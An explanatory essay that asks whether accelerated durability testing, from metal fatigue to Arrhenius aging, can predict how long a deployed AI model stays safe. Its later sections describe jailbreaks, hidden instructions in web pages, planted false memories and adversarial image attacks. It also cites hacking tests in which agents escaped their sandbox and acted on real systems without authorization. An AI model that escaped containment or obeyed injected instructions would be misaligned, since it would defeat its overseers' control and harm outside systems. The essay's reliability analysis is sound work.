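# Can durability testing predict how long a deployed AI model stays safe?

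## How do engineers show that a part will last its design life?

Durability testing is the branch of engineering concerned with how long a product keeps doing its job. Manufacturers want to know this before they ship, but they usually can't test for a product's whole service life, the period over which it has to stay in use and meet its requirements. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a communications satellite, whose builders may have eight months to test components that should then work for 10 or 15 years. Engineers usually use accelerated tests instead, in which they run samples harder, hotter or more often than customers will, see what breaks, and convert the result into a prediction for normal use. To convert it, they use an acceleration factor, which is the number of hours (or cycles, or miles) of normal service that one hour of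 testing represents.

AI developers face a similar problem. They test a model for some weeks and release it, and then people use it for months or years, attack it, retrain it, and ask it about a world that has changed since the test. Could a short, hard test show how long such a model stays safe? That depends on whether software has counterparts to the conditions that make extrapolation work for steel and paint, so we need to identify those conditions precisely.

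### Running it more often

The simplest way to speed up a test is to cut out the idle time. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the acceleration factor is 112/8 = 14, so the bearing should wear out in roughly 10 months. Thomas (2015), in *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, a report from Sandia, the American nuclear-weapons laboratory, repeats a textbook example about a toaster. Two uses a day for 20 years come to 14,600 uses, which a tester can complete in 40 days at 365 uses a day.

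Both calculations assume what Escobar and Meeker call reciprocity, which means that the number of cycles a product survives doesn't depend on how fast the cycles come. This assumption can easily be false. At 365 uses a day, the toaster has just under four minutes per use, including cooling, and if it never cools properly, the test measures heat damage that wouldn't occur in normal use. A fast test can also overestimate a part's life, because some parts, such as certain ones in copying machines, last for more cycles when the machine runs faster. Where reciprocity fails, engineers often raise the ratio of the test rate to the normal rate to a power p, which they estimate by testing at two or more rates. If p were 0.8 for the washing-machine bearing, the factor would drop from 14 to about 8, and 10 months on the test bench would represent 7 years of use instead of 12.

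Such a calculation needs a measure of exposure, which is the amount of use over which engineers count failures, such as loads of washing, landings, heartbeats or miles. It also needs an estimate of how the risk changes as exposure builds up. The hazard is the chance that a part fails in the next unit of exposure, given that it has survived so far. A part with a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 per hour is as likely to fail in the next hour after 5,000 hours of use as it was when new, whereas the hazard of a part that wears out rises with use. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), in its advice to the US Department of Defense, points out that preventive maintenance wastes money if the hazard is constant, because an old part is no less reliable than its replacement.

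### Fatigue, and the exponent

Metal fatigue is the best-studied case. A repeated load opens a small crack, and each further cycle lengthens it until the rest of the part can't carry the load and snaps. To measure how many cycles a metal survives, a laboratory sets a fixed stress amplitude, S, for each of several identical specimens and cycles each one until it breaks or reaches a preset number of cycles. Plotting S against the number of cycles survived, N, gives the S-N curve.

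Specimens that outlast a fatigue test leave an important gap in the data, because they show only that their lives are longer than the test. *Modern Statistical Models and Methods for Estimating Fatigue-Life and Fatigue-Strength Distributions* (Meeker, Escobar and colleagues, 2022) analyzes data on a titanium alloy widely used in aircraft. The laboratory tested 72 specimens at four stress levels and put 37 of them at the lowest, because it expected few failures there. Of those 37, 28 had not broken when their tests stopped, after 30 to 46 million cycles. The data on lifetimes are therefore thinnest at the lowest stress, which is usually the closest to the stress in service.

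The simplest law for the curve is Basquin's, from 1910:

N = C·S^(−m)

Engineers fit the constants C and m to the material. Taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line, log N = log C − m·log S, and engineers extrapolate along it from the test stress to the service stress.

Say a bracket breaks after 100,000 cycles at 1.5 times its normal stress, and the engineer takes m to be 5. Since 1.5^5 is about 7.6, the engineer predicts a life of 760,000 cycles in normal use. If m is really 3, the overload shortened the bracket's life only 3.4-fold, and an identical bracket in normal use will break at about 340,000 cycles. The prediction is more than twice the true life, and the engineer could not have found the mistake by examining the broken bracket. The error grows with the overload. At three times normal stress, taking m to be 5 instead of 3 makes the prediction nine times the true life.

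Real tests can leave this much doubt about the exponent. Escobar and Meeker report a test of insulation for electrical generators, where the same power law applies with voltage in place of mechanical stress. Engineers put 75 samples under 170 to 220 volts per millimetre for 6,480 hours, and 39 survived. The aim was to predict the insulation's life in service at 120 volts per millimetre. The best estimate of the exponent was 9, which means an hour at 170 volts per millimetre ages the insulation as much as about 23 hours of service. With an exponent of 7 it would be about 11 hours, and with an exponent of 11 about 46.

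The line is often curved, too. Meeker and Escobar's group call curvature ubiquitous in S-N data (stress plotted against cycles to failure), especially when tests reach low stresses, where parts last longer than a straight line predicts. Most specialists believe that steel and some titanium alloys have a fatigue limit, a stress below which cycling does no permanent damage, though some disagree. If curvature were the only complication, a straight line fitted at high stress would err on the safe side by underestimating life. But lifetimes also vary more at low stress, and the early failures are the ones that kill people. Escobar and Meeker warn that an analyst who assumes the same scatter at every stress can overestimate life at low stress.

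For that reason, regulators set requirements for the earliest failures rather than the average life. The fatigue review by Meeker and colleagues describes this approach for the turbine disks in jet engines, where a fracture can bring down the aircraft. The US aviation regulator has manufacturers estimate the number of flights by which one disk in a thousand would fail, then take the lower 95% confidence bound on that number. Each disk is retired when it reaches that count, even if it looks sound, though some programmes also inspect disks along the way. For heart valves and stents, the design life is 10 or 15 years (400 or 600 million heartbeats), and the usual requirement is 95% confidence that more than 90% of devices last that long. This is a much looser standard than one failure in a thousand, but device makers can test to the full count. In one study, laboratories bent nickel-titanium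 wire, an implant material, in warm saline for up to a billion cycles, which is more than the number of heartbeats in a 15-year design life.

### Loads that vary

The stress on a part in service is rarely constant, so engineers usually add up the damage from each cycle. Under the rule they use, a cycle at stress S uses up 1/N(S) of the part's life, where N(S) is the number of cycles to failure at that stress, taken from the S-N curve. The rule predicts failure when these fractions add up to 1. Palmgren proposed it for ball bearings in 1924, and Miner later derived it. According to *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* (2019), it is still by far the most used rule in fatigue design.

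Suppose a bracket survives 1,000,000 cycles at its normal stress. With m = 5, it survives about 132,000 cycles at 1.5 times that stress. If each day brings 900 normal cycles and 100 heavy ones, the normal cycles use up 900/1,000,000 = 0.00090 of the bracket's life and the heavy ones use up 100/132,000 = 0.00076. The total is 0.00166 a day, so the bracket fails after about 600 days. The heavy cycles are a tenth of the total but do nearly half the damage. A designer who assumed that all 1,000 daily cycles were normal would expect the bracket to last 1,000 days.

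Identical specimens break at different times, so "fails when the sum reaches 1" needs a more precise definition. *Probabilistic formulation of Miner's rule and application to structural fatigue* (Cartiaux, Ehrlacher and colleagues, 2023) defines it in terms of probability. Each S-N curve is drawn for a probability p, and the curve for p = 5% gives the cycle count at which 5% of specimens have broken. When Miner's rule uses that curve, 5% of parts under the varying load have broken by the time the sum reaches 1. In the version the paper works out most fully, the share still intact at a damage sum D is (1 − p)^(D^k), where k describes how tightly the lifetimes cluster. With p = 5% and k = 1.5, the values in the paper's simulation, 95% of parts survive to a sum of 1 and about 86% to a sum of 2.

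Their proof assumes that all the randomness lies in the specimen's initial flaws, that the damage from a cycle depends only on the specimen's present state and the size of that cycle, and that lifetimes have the same spread at every stress, apart from a scaling factor. Cartiaux and colleagues regard the last assumption as less fundamental than the others but often true in practice. That is hard to reconcile with the fatigue review, which found in many data sets that scatter grows at low stress.

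The rule also ignores the order of the loads. The fractions add up to the same total whichever loads come first, and *Probabilistic characterization of the effect of transient stochastic loads* (2020) notes that the standard way of counting cycles for the rule ignores their time order. Real damage can depend on that order, because a heavy load may start a crack that later light loads extend but would not have started on their own. *A non-linear damage accumulation fatigue model for predicting strain life* (2012) describes the rule's inaccuracy as well known and attributes the rule's popularity to its simplicity and to how little data it needs. More accurate rules existed, but they required substantially more testing.

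### Wear

Abrasion is easier to follow because the damage is visible long before the part fails. The tester rubs a sample against a rough surface under a known load and measures how much material is lost. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025) use tyres as an example in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*. The tread gets shallower with distance, and below some depth the tyre is no longer safe. The paper defines failure time as the first moment the measured damage reaches a threshold, though for a tyre this "time" can be mileage.

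Suppose a new tyre has 8 mm of tread, the threshold is 1.6 mm, and 10,000 km on a test track removes 0.8 mm. The tyre can lose 6.4 mm, so it lasts 80,000 km if wear is steady. A rougher track that wears the tread four times as fast would shorten the test to 2,500 km, provided engineers have measured that ratio by running tyres on both surfaces.

No tyre had to fail for this estimate, which is a great advantage when failures are rare or expensive. But the result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 3 mm, the same tyre lasts 62,500 km, and Clark and colleagues warn that different thresholds applied to the same measurements can give wildly different lifetimes. The method also requires measurable degradation, and the National Research Council notes that some systems show none in use before they suddenly fail.

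### Heat, light and damp

Environmental exposure tests are for products that decay whether or not anyone uses them. Thomas gives round figures for a battery in storage: 10 years of useful life at 25 °C, six months at 55 °C. Heat speeds up the chemical reactions that consume the battery's materials, and the standard formula for this is the Arrhenius relationship, which Svante Arrhenius found empirically in the late 1800s. The acceleration factor between a service temperature and a test temperature is

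AF = exp[E × (11,605/T_use − 11,605/T_test)]

with both temperatures in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). E is the activation energy in electronvolts, roughly the energy barrier that the reaction has to get over. It plays the part that m plays in Basquin's law: a constant in the exponent that somebody has to know.

Escobar and Meeker apply the formula to a glued electronic component that its makers designed for 50 °C and planned to test at 120 °C. Experience with the product put E between 0.4 and 0.6. The acceleration factor is 12.9 if E is 0.4, 24.5 if it is 0.5, and 46.4 if it is 0.6. So 1,000 hours in the oven could represent anywhere from a year and a half to more than five years of service, depending on E, which a test at only one temperature can't determine.

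Engineers therefore test at several temperatures. In another example, they wanted to know whether an electronic device would hold up for 10,000 and 30,000 hours at 10 °C. None of 30 units failed at that temperature, while 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. The three hotter groups are enough to fit a line and estimate E. But because no units failed at 10 °C, the temperature that matters, that group offers only a weak check on the line's prediction there.

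The best measure of a plastic or paint's exposure to sunlight is the total ultraviolet radiation it has absorbed, weighted by how much harm each wavelength does. Commercial test sites use mirrors to concentrate daylight to, say, five times its normal strength. This assumes reciprocity, meaning that five times the light for a fifth of the time does the same damage, and researchers have reported materials for which that fails. Outdoors, the ultraviolet dose also varies constantly. In one study that Clark and colleagues describe, researchers put 36 coated specimens outside in Gaithersburg, Maryland, between 2002 and 2006, while sensors recorded ultraviolet dose, temperature and humidity throughout, so they could relate the damage to the weather each specimen had been exposed to.

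### Tests that only look for weaknesses

A highly accelerated life test, or HALT, resembles these tests but has a different purpose. Engineers subject a prototype to extreme temperatures, rapid temperature swings and vibration, often in combination, until it breaks. They then find the cause, fix the design and repeat the test. Thomas accepts the common view that HALT makes products sturdier. The test doesn't provide an estimate of how long they last, because no known law relates an hour of such treatment to a year on a shelf. The National Research Council likewise says that HALT results are not for assessing reliability.

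Practitioners disagree about whether HALT can measure reliability. Thomas quotes one handbook that describes its purpose as improving reliability, not determining it, and another whose author maintains that the method can be used to calculate a reliability number. Thomas found the second author's explanation vague, and it referred readers to patents.

A HALT test can reveal a failure that doesn't matter in practice. Thomas retells a case from the statistician Wayne Nelson about a television transformer. The manufacturer already had hundreds of thousands in service when an engineer ran a HALT test and found a new way for the transformer to fail. The company redesigned it, but the redesign was a waste because no transformer of the old design ever failed that way in a customer's home.

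### When the extrapolation holds

Meeker and Escobar (1998), in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, wrote that this kind of extrapolation has many dangerous pitfalls. In 2013, Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos published a longer list, which includes "attempting to predict life from a HALT" (highly accelerated life test). Most problems arise when one of four things is missing: the same failure mechanism in the test and in service, a known law that links stress to life, samples that represent the product, and a known service load.

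A failure mechanism is the process that produces a failure, such as crack growth in metal. High enough stress tends to introduce a new mechanism. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of electromagnet insulation at five voltage levels, from 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimetre, which engineers used to predict its life at 50. The results at four levels fell close to a straight line. At the fifth, the insulation failed in a different way, probably from a build-up of heat, and the analysts discarded those results. In a test of light-emitting diodes, the results from the hottest group had to be discarded for the same reason, after engineers who included them calculated physically impossible lifetimes.

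Those analysts were lucky that the extra mechanism was visible. A worse problem arises when a test hides a mechanism that will matter in service. The Arrhenius factors for the glued component show how this can happen. Suppose the glue can fail in two ways. In the oven at 120 °C, process A (activation energy 0.6) would break the bond after 1,000 hours and process B (activation energy 0.4) after 2,000, so every sample fails by A and nobody sees B. Cooling to 50 °C slows A by a factor of 46.4 but B by only 12.9, so in service A would take 46,400 hours and B takes 25,800. The engineer predicts a life of a little over five years, but the bond fails after about three, through a process that did not appear in the test data.

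The same arithmetic can reverse a comparison between products. Suppose two glues, A and B, fail in different ways. B could last twice as long as A in the oven, while A lasts about 80% longer than B in service. For a buyer who only wants to know which glue is better and doesn't much care how many years it lasts, this reversal is arguably worse than an error in the predicted lifetime.

The best laws relating stress to life come from physics or chemistry. Often engineers have only a curve that has fitted similar products before, and test data are of limited help in checking it. Escobar and Meeker describe a life test on springs in which the estimated time by which 10% would fail was 900 million cycles if life followed a power law in the size of the stroke, and 84 million if the logarithm of life fell in a straight line with stroke size. The measurements favoured the power law without ruling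 out the other. The engineers were fairly confident because of experience with the same kind of failure in similar materials. Escobar and Meeker also say that test data will generally expose only gross errors in the assumed law, and typically none at all near service conditions, where there are hardly any failures. They cite a rule of thumb from the reliability engineer R. A. Evans that acceleration factors of 10 are not unreasonable, but much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". Two of their three acceleration factors for the generator insulation are well above 10.

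Stressing a product in several ways at once makes it harder to determine the law relating stress to lifetime. In one analysis of a test that raised temperature and electric current together, the researchers added a term for the interaction between the two because it improved the fit. Extrapolated to normal use, their formula predicted a shorter life than the product had under the harsher test conditions.

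The test samples must represent what the factory will sell. For fatigue data, engineers draw specimens from several production batches and assign them to stress levels at random. A few carefully made prototypes are a poor substitute, and Thomas notes that testing them doesn't reveal defects introduced by later changes in the production process. According to the National Research Council, accelerated tests work best where one failure mode predominates and depends on a single type of stress, so engineers mostly run them on components. A complete system can fail in many ways, each speeding up at its own rate, and Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos count system-level life tests among the pitfalls of accelerated testing.

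Engineers also have to specify the load. Reliability always depends on the environment and the nature of use, according to the National Research Council, so a lifetime without a stated pattern of use doesn't mean much. For a turbine disk, engineers start from a flight mission and calculate the stress at each critical point of the part. They test other products in conditions that hardly exist outside the laboratory. HBK's *accelerated testing with the inverse power law*, a page from a maker of test equipment, discusses an acidic solution, nicknamed "salad dressing", that speeds up the corrosion of vehicle parts. Little of it turns up on real roads, so relating life in the chamber to life on the road takes a lot of work. Idle time is easier to forget. A washing machine that runs around the clock never sits damp for three days between washes, so if damp is what ruins the bearing, the fast test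 will miss it.

When engineers can't describe the service environment well, they can fall back on field data from an older product. In *Using Accelerated Life Tests Results to Predict Product Field Reliability*, Meeker, Escobar and Hong fit a model that relates a product's laboratory results to its field records, such as warranty returns. The manufacturer can then use that model to predict a new product's field life from its laboratory test, as long as the new product goes into the same environment. The method is sensible, but it requires an older product that has already been in use for a while.

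### Terms for AI systems

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that reply to text with text and can increasingly act through other software. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training sets and that determine how the model responds to an input. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples.

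A safety property is a stated, measurable limit on harmful behaviour, for instance that the model refuses at least 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. A safeguard is anything that maintains such a property. Developers can build one into the model's weights by training it to refuse, or add one outside the weights, such as a classifier, a separate program that screens incoming or outgoing messages. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past the safeguards, such as a forbidden question written as a scene from a play. Exposure for such a system might be the number of conversations or the number of tool calls, which are single actions the model takes through other software.

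Distribution drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in the correct response to them. New slang for a drug changes the inputs, and a new law can change the correct answer to an old question. A deployed model's configuration is its exact combination of weights, standing instructions from the operator, surrounding classifiers, tools and any memory kept from earlier conversations. Two companies that run the same weights with different instructions have different configurations.

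## What in a deployed AI system can wear out, and what would a test put under stress?

The obvious objection to durability testing for AI is that a model has nothing in it to wear out. Its weights are numbers in a file, and answering questions doesn't change them. A copy loaded in three years will match the one the developer tested. The computers that run the model do age. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) note in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that hardware errors, such as a flipped bit in memory, can become more frequent over time. But an operator can replace the chip and reload the file, whereas a cracked bracket can't be restored from a copy.

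Hong and colleagues, a group of statisticians at Virginia Tech, accept that software usually does not age. But a safety property, such as refusing 99% of dangerous requests, can change while the model's weights stay fixed, because it also depends on which requests people send, what else the model has in front of it when it replies, and the programs around it.

### What changes while a model is in service

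The inputs to a deployed model change because the world changes. After its training data end, people ask it about drugs, laws and software that the data don't cover. The share of such questions grows month by month, even for a model that hardly anyone uses.

A deployed system can also become less safe as attackers learn how to get around its safeguards, even if the model itself doesn't change. A jailbreak discovered in the eighth month would have worked just as well in the first, but nobody knew about it. Once someone publishes it, others can use it too.

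A model processes the conversation so far before each reply, so its hundredth reply depends on 99 earlier exchanges, and a test made of single questions includes none of them. Some systems also save notes from one session to the next. This matters most for agents, systems in which a model plans a task and carries it out through other software. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that an agent's later behaviour can depend on stored task lists, permissions and credentials, and that an attacker can plant a false memory that later steers the agent. Stored memory is probably more like a growing crack than anything else that changes in service, because it builds up with use.

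The weights also change if someone retrains them. A customer may fine-tune a model on company documents, or the developer may release a new version. Some experimental systems update their own weights from experience.

The last thing that can wear out is the software around the model. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated repair procedure from a document store. The model presents the procedure as current, and the technician follows it. No single component has failed, and a test of the model alone would have shown nothing wrong.

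A tester can speed up some of these changes more than others. A conversation ages with each exchange and a fine-tuned model with each training example, and a tester can supply either quickly. But a tester has to wait for new events to happen in the world. Attackers' knowledge is somewhere in between. A developer can hire people to attack a model for a month, but it's unclear how many of the attacks that the public would later devise they would find.

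### Programs that do age

Software can wear out in an almost literal way, as errors build up inside a running program until someone restarts it. Engineers call this "software aging." A common cause is a memory leak, in which a program keeps reserving memory but fails to release some of it, until the machine slows down or crashes.

A famous example involves a clock. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The US General Accounting Office investigated and traced the failure to arithmetic. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, and the computer's 24-bit version of it was too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about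 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so its clock was off by

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

Extrapolation worked very well on this fault. Two weeks earlier, the Army had received Israeli data showing that after a Patriot had run for 8 hours, the zone in which its radar looked for a target had shifted by 20%. The error grows by the same amount every hour, so after 20 hours the shift would be 50%, enough to lose the target. The Army wrote a correction, but it reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day late. In the meantime, restarting the computer would have reset the clock.

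The servers behind a language model can also age in this sense, but they usually slow down or crash, and a restart fixes them. There is little reason to expect a memory leak to make a model more likely to explain how to build a bomb. A long conversation is more like the Patriot's clock, since a user can clear it by starting a new one.

### How long models actually serve

An engineer who plans a life test starts from the design life. For an AI model, the design life depends on who runs it. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers or a partner's, handles requests from customers, and decides when to stop serving the model. Three large developers publish these dates. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* covers the Claude models, OpenAI has a similar list for its GPT models, and Google announces changes to its Gemini models in a running log. Release dates for the older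 Gemini models come from Google's *Gemini deprecations*.

| Hosted model | Start | End | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
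| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 months |

Anthropic rules out retiring its newest models for about a year after release, and it gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI normally gives six months' notice for its main models. Neither company bases these dates on wear. Anthropic retires models to free up computing capacity for new ones, and it says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

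A model's name can stay in use after the model behind it has been replaced. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a customer who changed nothing now gets replies from different weights. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, Google will do the same with Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, nine weeks after that model's release.

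These service lives are short compared with those of most products that go through durability tests. The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, and heart valves and stents have design lives of 10 or 15 years. If a hosted model serves for 12 to 30 months, a two-month test would need an acceleration factor of only 6 to 15, which is close to the factor of 10 that Evans's rule of thumb allows for hardware.

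Open-weight models are a harder case because nobody can retire them once their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A person who downloaded Llama 2 when Meta released it in July 2023 can still run it today and in ten years' time, and Meta can't recall or patch that copy. Such a model is more like an implant than a hosted service, except that it has no design life to test against.

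Applications can also outlast the models inside them. A company may run the same customer-service assistant for years while replacing its model several times, so engineers have to decide whether to predict the life of the model or of the assistant.

### Three ways to speed up the test

In a 2023 journal paper, Hong and colleagues reviewed which standard methods of accelerated testing would work for AI. They set aside methods that speed up aging and noted that heat and voltage, the usual stresses, don't apply to software. That left them with three proposals.

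Testers can raise the use rate. A self-driving car that covers 200 miles a day will show its failures sooner than one that covers 20, if the conditions are comparable, and an algorithm on a computer can be run much faster still. Testers can also use harder input data, such as noisy data or deliberate attacks. Hong and colleagues give the example of face recognition, for which identical twins are an especially severe test. A third option is to change the operating environment so that the system faces situations outside its training data, such as snow for a driving system that learned in California. Hong and colleagues also mention injecting faults, such as corrupted values, into the running system.

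Raising the use rate works better for software than for most hardware. A model doesn't need to cool between uses as a toaster does, and a developer can start a thousand copies at once, each with the same weights and an empty conversation. So the number of conversations before a failure shouldn't depend on how fast the developer runs them. The rate can matter, though, if conversations share a memory and affect each other, or if a heavy load makes a screening classifier time out.

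To interpret a test that uses harder inputs, we need to know how much ordinary use it represents. Suppose one in 5,000 visitors to a building has an identical twin on the list of people the system must tell apart. Testing 1,000 such visitors then gives the system as many chances to confuse twins as 5 million ordinary visits would, which is a legitimate acceleration factor of 5,000. But this factor applies only to confusion between twins, and only in buildings where the share is one in 5,000.

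### Where the failures come from

Hong and colleagues have a formula that makes this reasoning general. They start with events that could cause trouble, such as an attack, a corrupted input or a situation that the training data didn't cover. Events of type j arrive at a rate λ_j, and each causes a failure with probability p_j. The overall failure rate is the sum over all types:

λ(t) = λ₁(t)·p₁ + λ₂(t)·p₂ + … + λ_k(t)·p_k

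The arrival rates depend on the outside world and can vary with time t, while the probabilities depend on the system's own properties, such as how well it detects unfamiliar inputs or withstands noise. Hong and colleagues model each p_j with a logistic function, which turns a weighted sum of those properties into a number between 0 and 1.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day. Users try a jailbreak in 20 of them, and 1% of those attempts work, which gives 0.2 failures a day. Another 500 conversations are about events after the model was trained, and one in 2,500 of those gets a harmful answer, which adds 0.2. In 5 conversations the assistant reads a web page containing hidden instructions, which it obeys 2% of the time, adding 0.1. The total is 0.5 failures a day.

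Now somebody publishes a better jailbreak. Attempts rise to 200 a day, and 5% succeed, so jailbreaks alone cause 10 failures a day. The total rises to 10.3, about 20 times what it was. To the operator, this looks just like a part wearing out, although the weights haven't changed.

In Hong and colleagues' notation, p_j doesn't vary with time, so any decline in a frozen model must come from changes in the arrival rates. The new jailbreak therefore has to be a new type of event, with an arrival rate of zero until someone invents it. This means that a tester who wants to predict the failure rate two years out needs a probability of failure for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

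The formula does show when a stress test can be converted into days of service. Suppose the developer tests the original assistant with 10,000 jailbreak attempts. At 20 attempts a day, that is 500 days' worth, and the 100 or so failures in the test are about as many as jailbreaks would cause in 500 days of service. This holds only if the attempts in the test succeed as often as real ones and the arrival rate stays at 20 a day. If the rate rises to 200, the same test covers only 50 days. Whatever the rate, the test doesn't cover questions about recent events.

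The conversion fails if the tester makes each input harder instead of sending more of them. Harder inputs raise p_j, so to convert the results back to normal service, the tester needs a law relating difficulty to failure, a counterpart of the S-N curve. Hong and colleagues don't provide one.

Arrival rates are also hard to obtain. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so. Hong and colleagues went through its 126 incidents in October 2021 and classed 72 as reliability failures, 29 of which involved deaths or injuries. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) reports 878 incidents in the database, but explains that these data can't give the probability of an incident, because nobody knows how many systems are in use and many incidents may go unreported.

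The formula also changes what "life" means, because an assistant that gives a harmful answer goes on to the next conversation, unlike a bracket, which breaks only once. Hong and colleagues treat such failures as recurrent events and model their rate instead of a lifetime. They add that some errors may be intrinsic to an AI algorithm, so that testing and repair can't remove them. They cite a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen that splits the failure rate into a part that declines over time and a part that stays fixed.

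An engineer can still define a lifetime from a failure rate by setting a limit, as with the tread on a tyre. If the operator tolerates 2 failures a day, the assistant's lifetime ends when the rate passes 2. To predict that date, someone has to measure how the rate changes over months. Zheng and colleagues, who set out to collect all the public data on AI reliability, wrote in February 2025 that such degradation data were "not yet seen in AI reliability".

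### An image classifier under repeated attack

The most detailed laboratory example is *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience* (Faddi, da Mata and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a classifier on 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, until it got about 70% right. They used the other 10,000 to make adversarial examples, which are pictures with added noise designed to cause mistakes.

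The experimenters used two methods of attack. The Fast Gradient Sign Method works out, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction. Projected Gradient Descent does this in many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. The experimenters drew the size of the noise at random between 0 and 1. In each of about 30 rounds, they attacked the classifier, mixed the altered pictures with clean ones, counted the misclassifications, and retrained the classifier on the mixture. *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning* (Faddi, 2023), a master's thesis that describes the same kind of experiment, calls this a min-max game because the classifier is trained to minimize the failures that the attacks are designed to maximize.

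Faddi and colleagues tested whether statistical models from software engineering could track the results. Standard models of this kind predict how many faults testers will have found by a given time. The models tracked misclassifications better when they included covariates, which are recorded conditions such as the size of the noise and the mix of attacks. Accuracy fell under attack and recovered with retraining, and a regression model that included interactions between covariates tracked these changes best.

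This is useful evidence that the methods run on AI data and give sensible fits. It is much weaker evidence about service life, mainly because the "failure time" is the position of the misclassified picture in the sequence, as Zheng and colleagues, who republished the data, explain. If the classifier gets the 312th picture wrong, it failed at time 312. That measures exposure, like a count of loads in a washing machine. But the classifier doesn't change from one picture to the next, so shuffling the pictures would have given different failure times for an identical classifier. It changes only between rounds, when somebody retrains it, and a round has no length in weeks or months.

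The range of noise is also a concern. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does in such work, a shift of 0.5 can turn a mid-grey pixel black or white. At that level, a person might not recognize the picture either. A classifier probably fails on a picture with almost nothing left in it for a different reason than it fails on one with a trace of noise. In a materials test, engineers would treat that as a change of failure mechanism and discard the results from the highest stress.

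### Agents

Pan and colleagues (September 2026) extend this approach to agents. They keep the methods of reliability engineering but reinterpret its terms. Stress can mean reworded requests, changed documents or malicious content. Repair can mean retraining the model, revising a policy or tightening its permissions. They suggest measuring exposure in task-hours or tool calls. They keep the three kinds of acceleration from Hong and colleagues and add conditions that only an agent can encounter, including web pages that contain traps, corrupted memories, tools it has no permission to use, and crashes mid-task.

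The system under test becomes much larger than the model. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels: a technical component, the loop in which the agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network or organization around it. Their example is tests of hacking ability in which agents got out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The agent finds a way out to the internet, which is a component failure. It keeps going after leaving the sandbox, so the loop's stopping rule has failed. It affects real systems without authorization, which is a failure of conduct, and weak oversight of the test is a governance failure at the level of the organization. They also cite fault-injection experiments by Tan and colleagues, who found that an agent's reliability depends on the software around it as well as on the model.

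The definition of failure also has to change. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning, and they count it as a success when an agent notices a gap in its reasoning and asks a human. Severity matters too, because most of an agent's failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, so an agent that fails less often isn't necessarily safer.

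Multiplying the failure rates of several agents is risky because it assumes that they fail independently. If two agents check the same actions and each misses 1 bad action in 100, both would miss 1 in 10,000 under that assumption. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. In the worst case, both agents would miss the same 1 in 100, and the second check would add nothing.

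Pan and colleagues set a modest goal for accelerated tests of agents, which is to characterize how the system degrades and check that people can detect, contain and recover from failures before similar conditions arise in service. Such tests are closer to HALT than to a test that predicts a lifetime. They also hold that evidence from a test expires when the model, its documents or its tools change. For a hosted assistant, such a change may come within weeks.

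### Three years of use in two weeks

An assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day will handle 10.95 million in three years (1,095 days). A developer could run that many in a two-week test, at about 780,000 a day, or nine a second. Measured in conversations, the acceleration factor is 1,095/14, or about 78. This factor is sound for failures that depend only on the number of separate conversations, and calculating it doesn't require a power law or an activation energy.

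But the test would cover only two weeks of news, the jailbreaks known at the time, and a single configuration. With each model deployed for 12 to 16 months, the real assistant would use about three models in three years, and each would handle roughly 4 million conversations. Most of the 11 million conversations in the test would therefore represent conversations that the tested model will never have.

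The developer could try to add the missing changes to the test by writing questions about invented laws, filling the assistant's memory with three years of made-up notes, or paying ten experts to attack it for the whole two weeks. These additions are worth making and would probably expose real weaknesses. But to turn the results into a prediction, the developer has to know how many months of public effort ten experts can match in two weeks, and how many months of news a hundred invented laws are equivalent to.

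Nobody has established such an acceleration factor. Hong and colleagues called modelling it "the key step" and left it for later work. Zheng and colleagues gave the Arrhenius relationship, a law about temperature, as an example. Five years after the first of these papers, Pan and colleagues listed more kinds of stress but gave no factor for any of them.

A developer could borrow the manufacturers' method of relating laboratory results to an older product's field record. It would need a retired model with a log of each failure and the amount of use, version, tools and memory settings at the time. Pan and colleagues report that no such field repository exists yet for agents, and they consider this lack of measurements a bigger obstacle than any shortage of theory.

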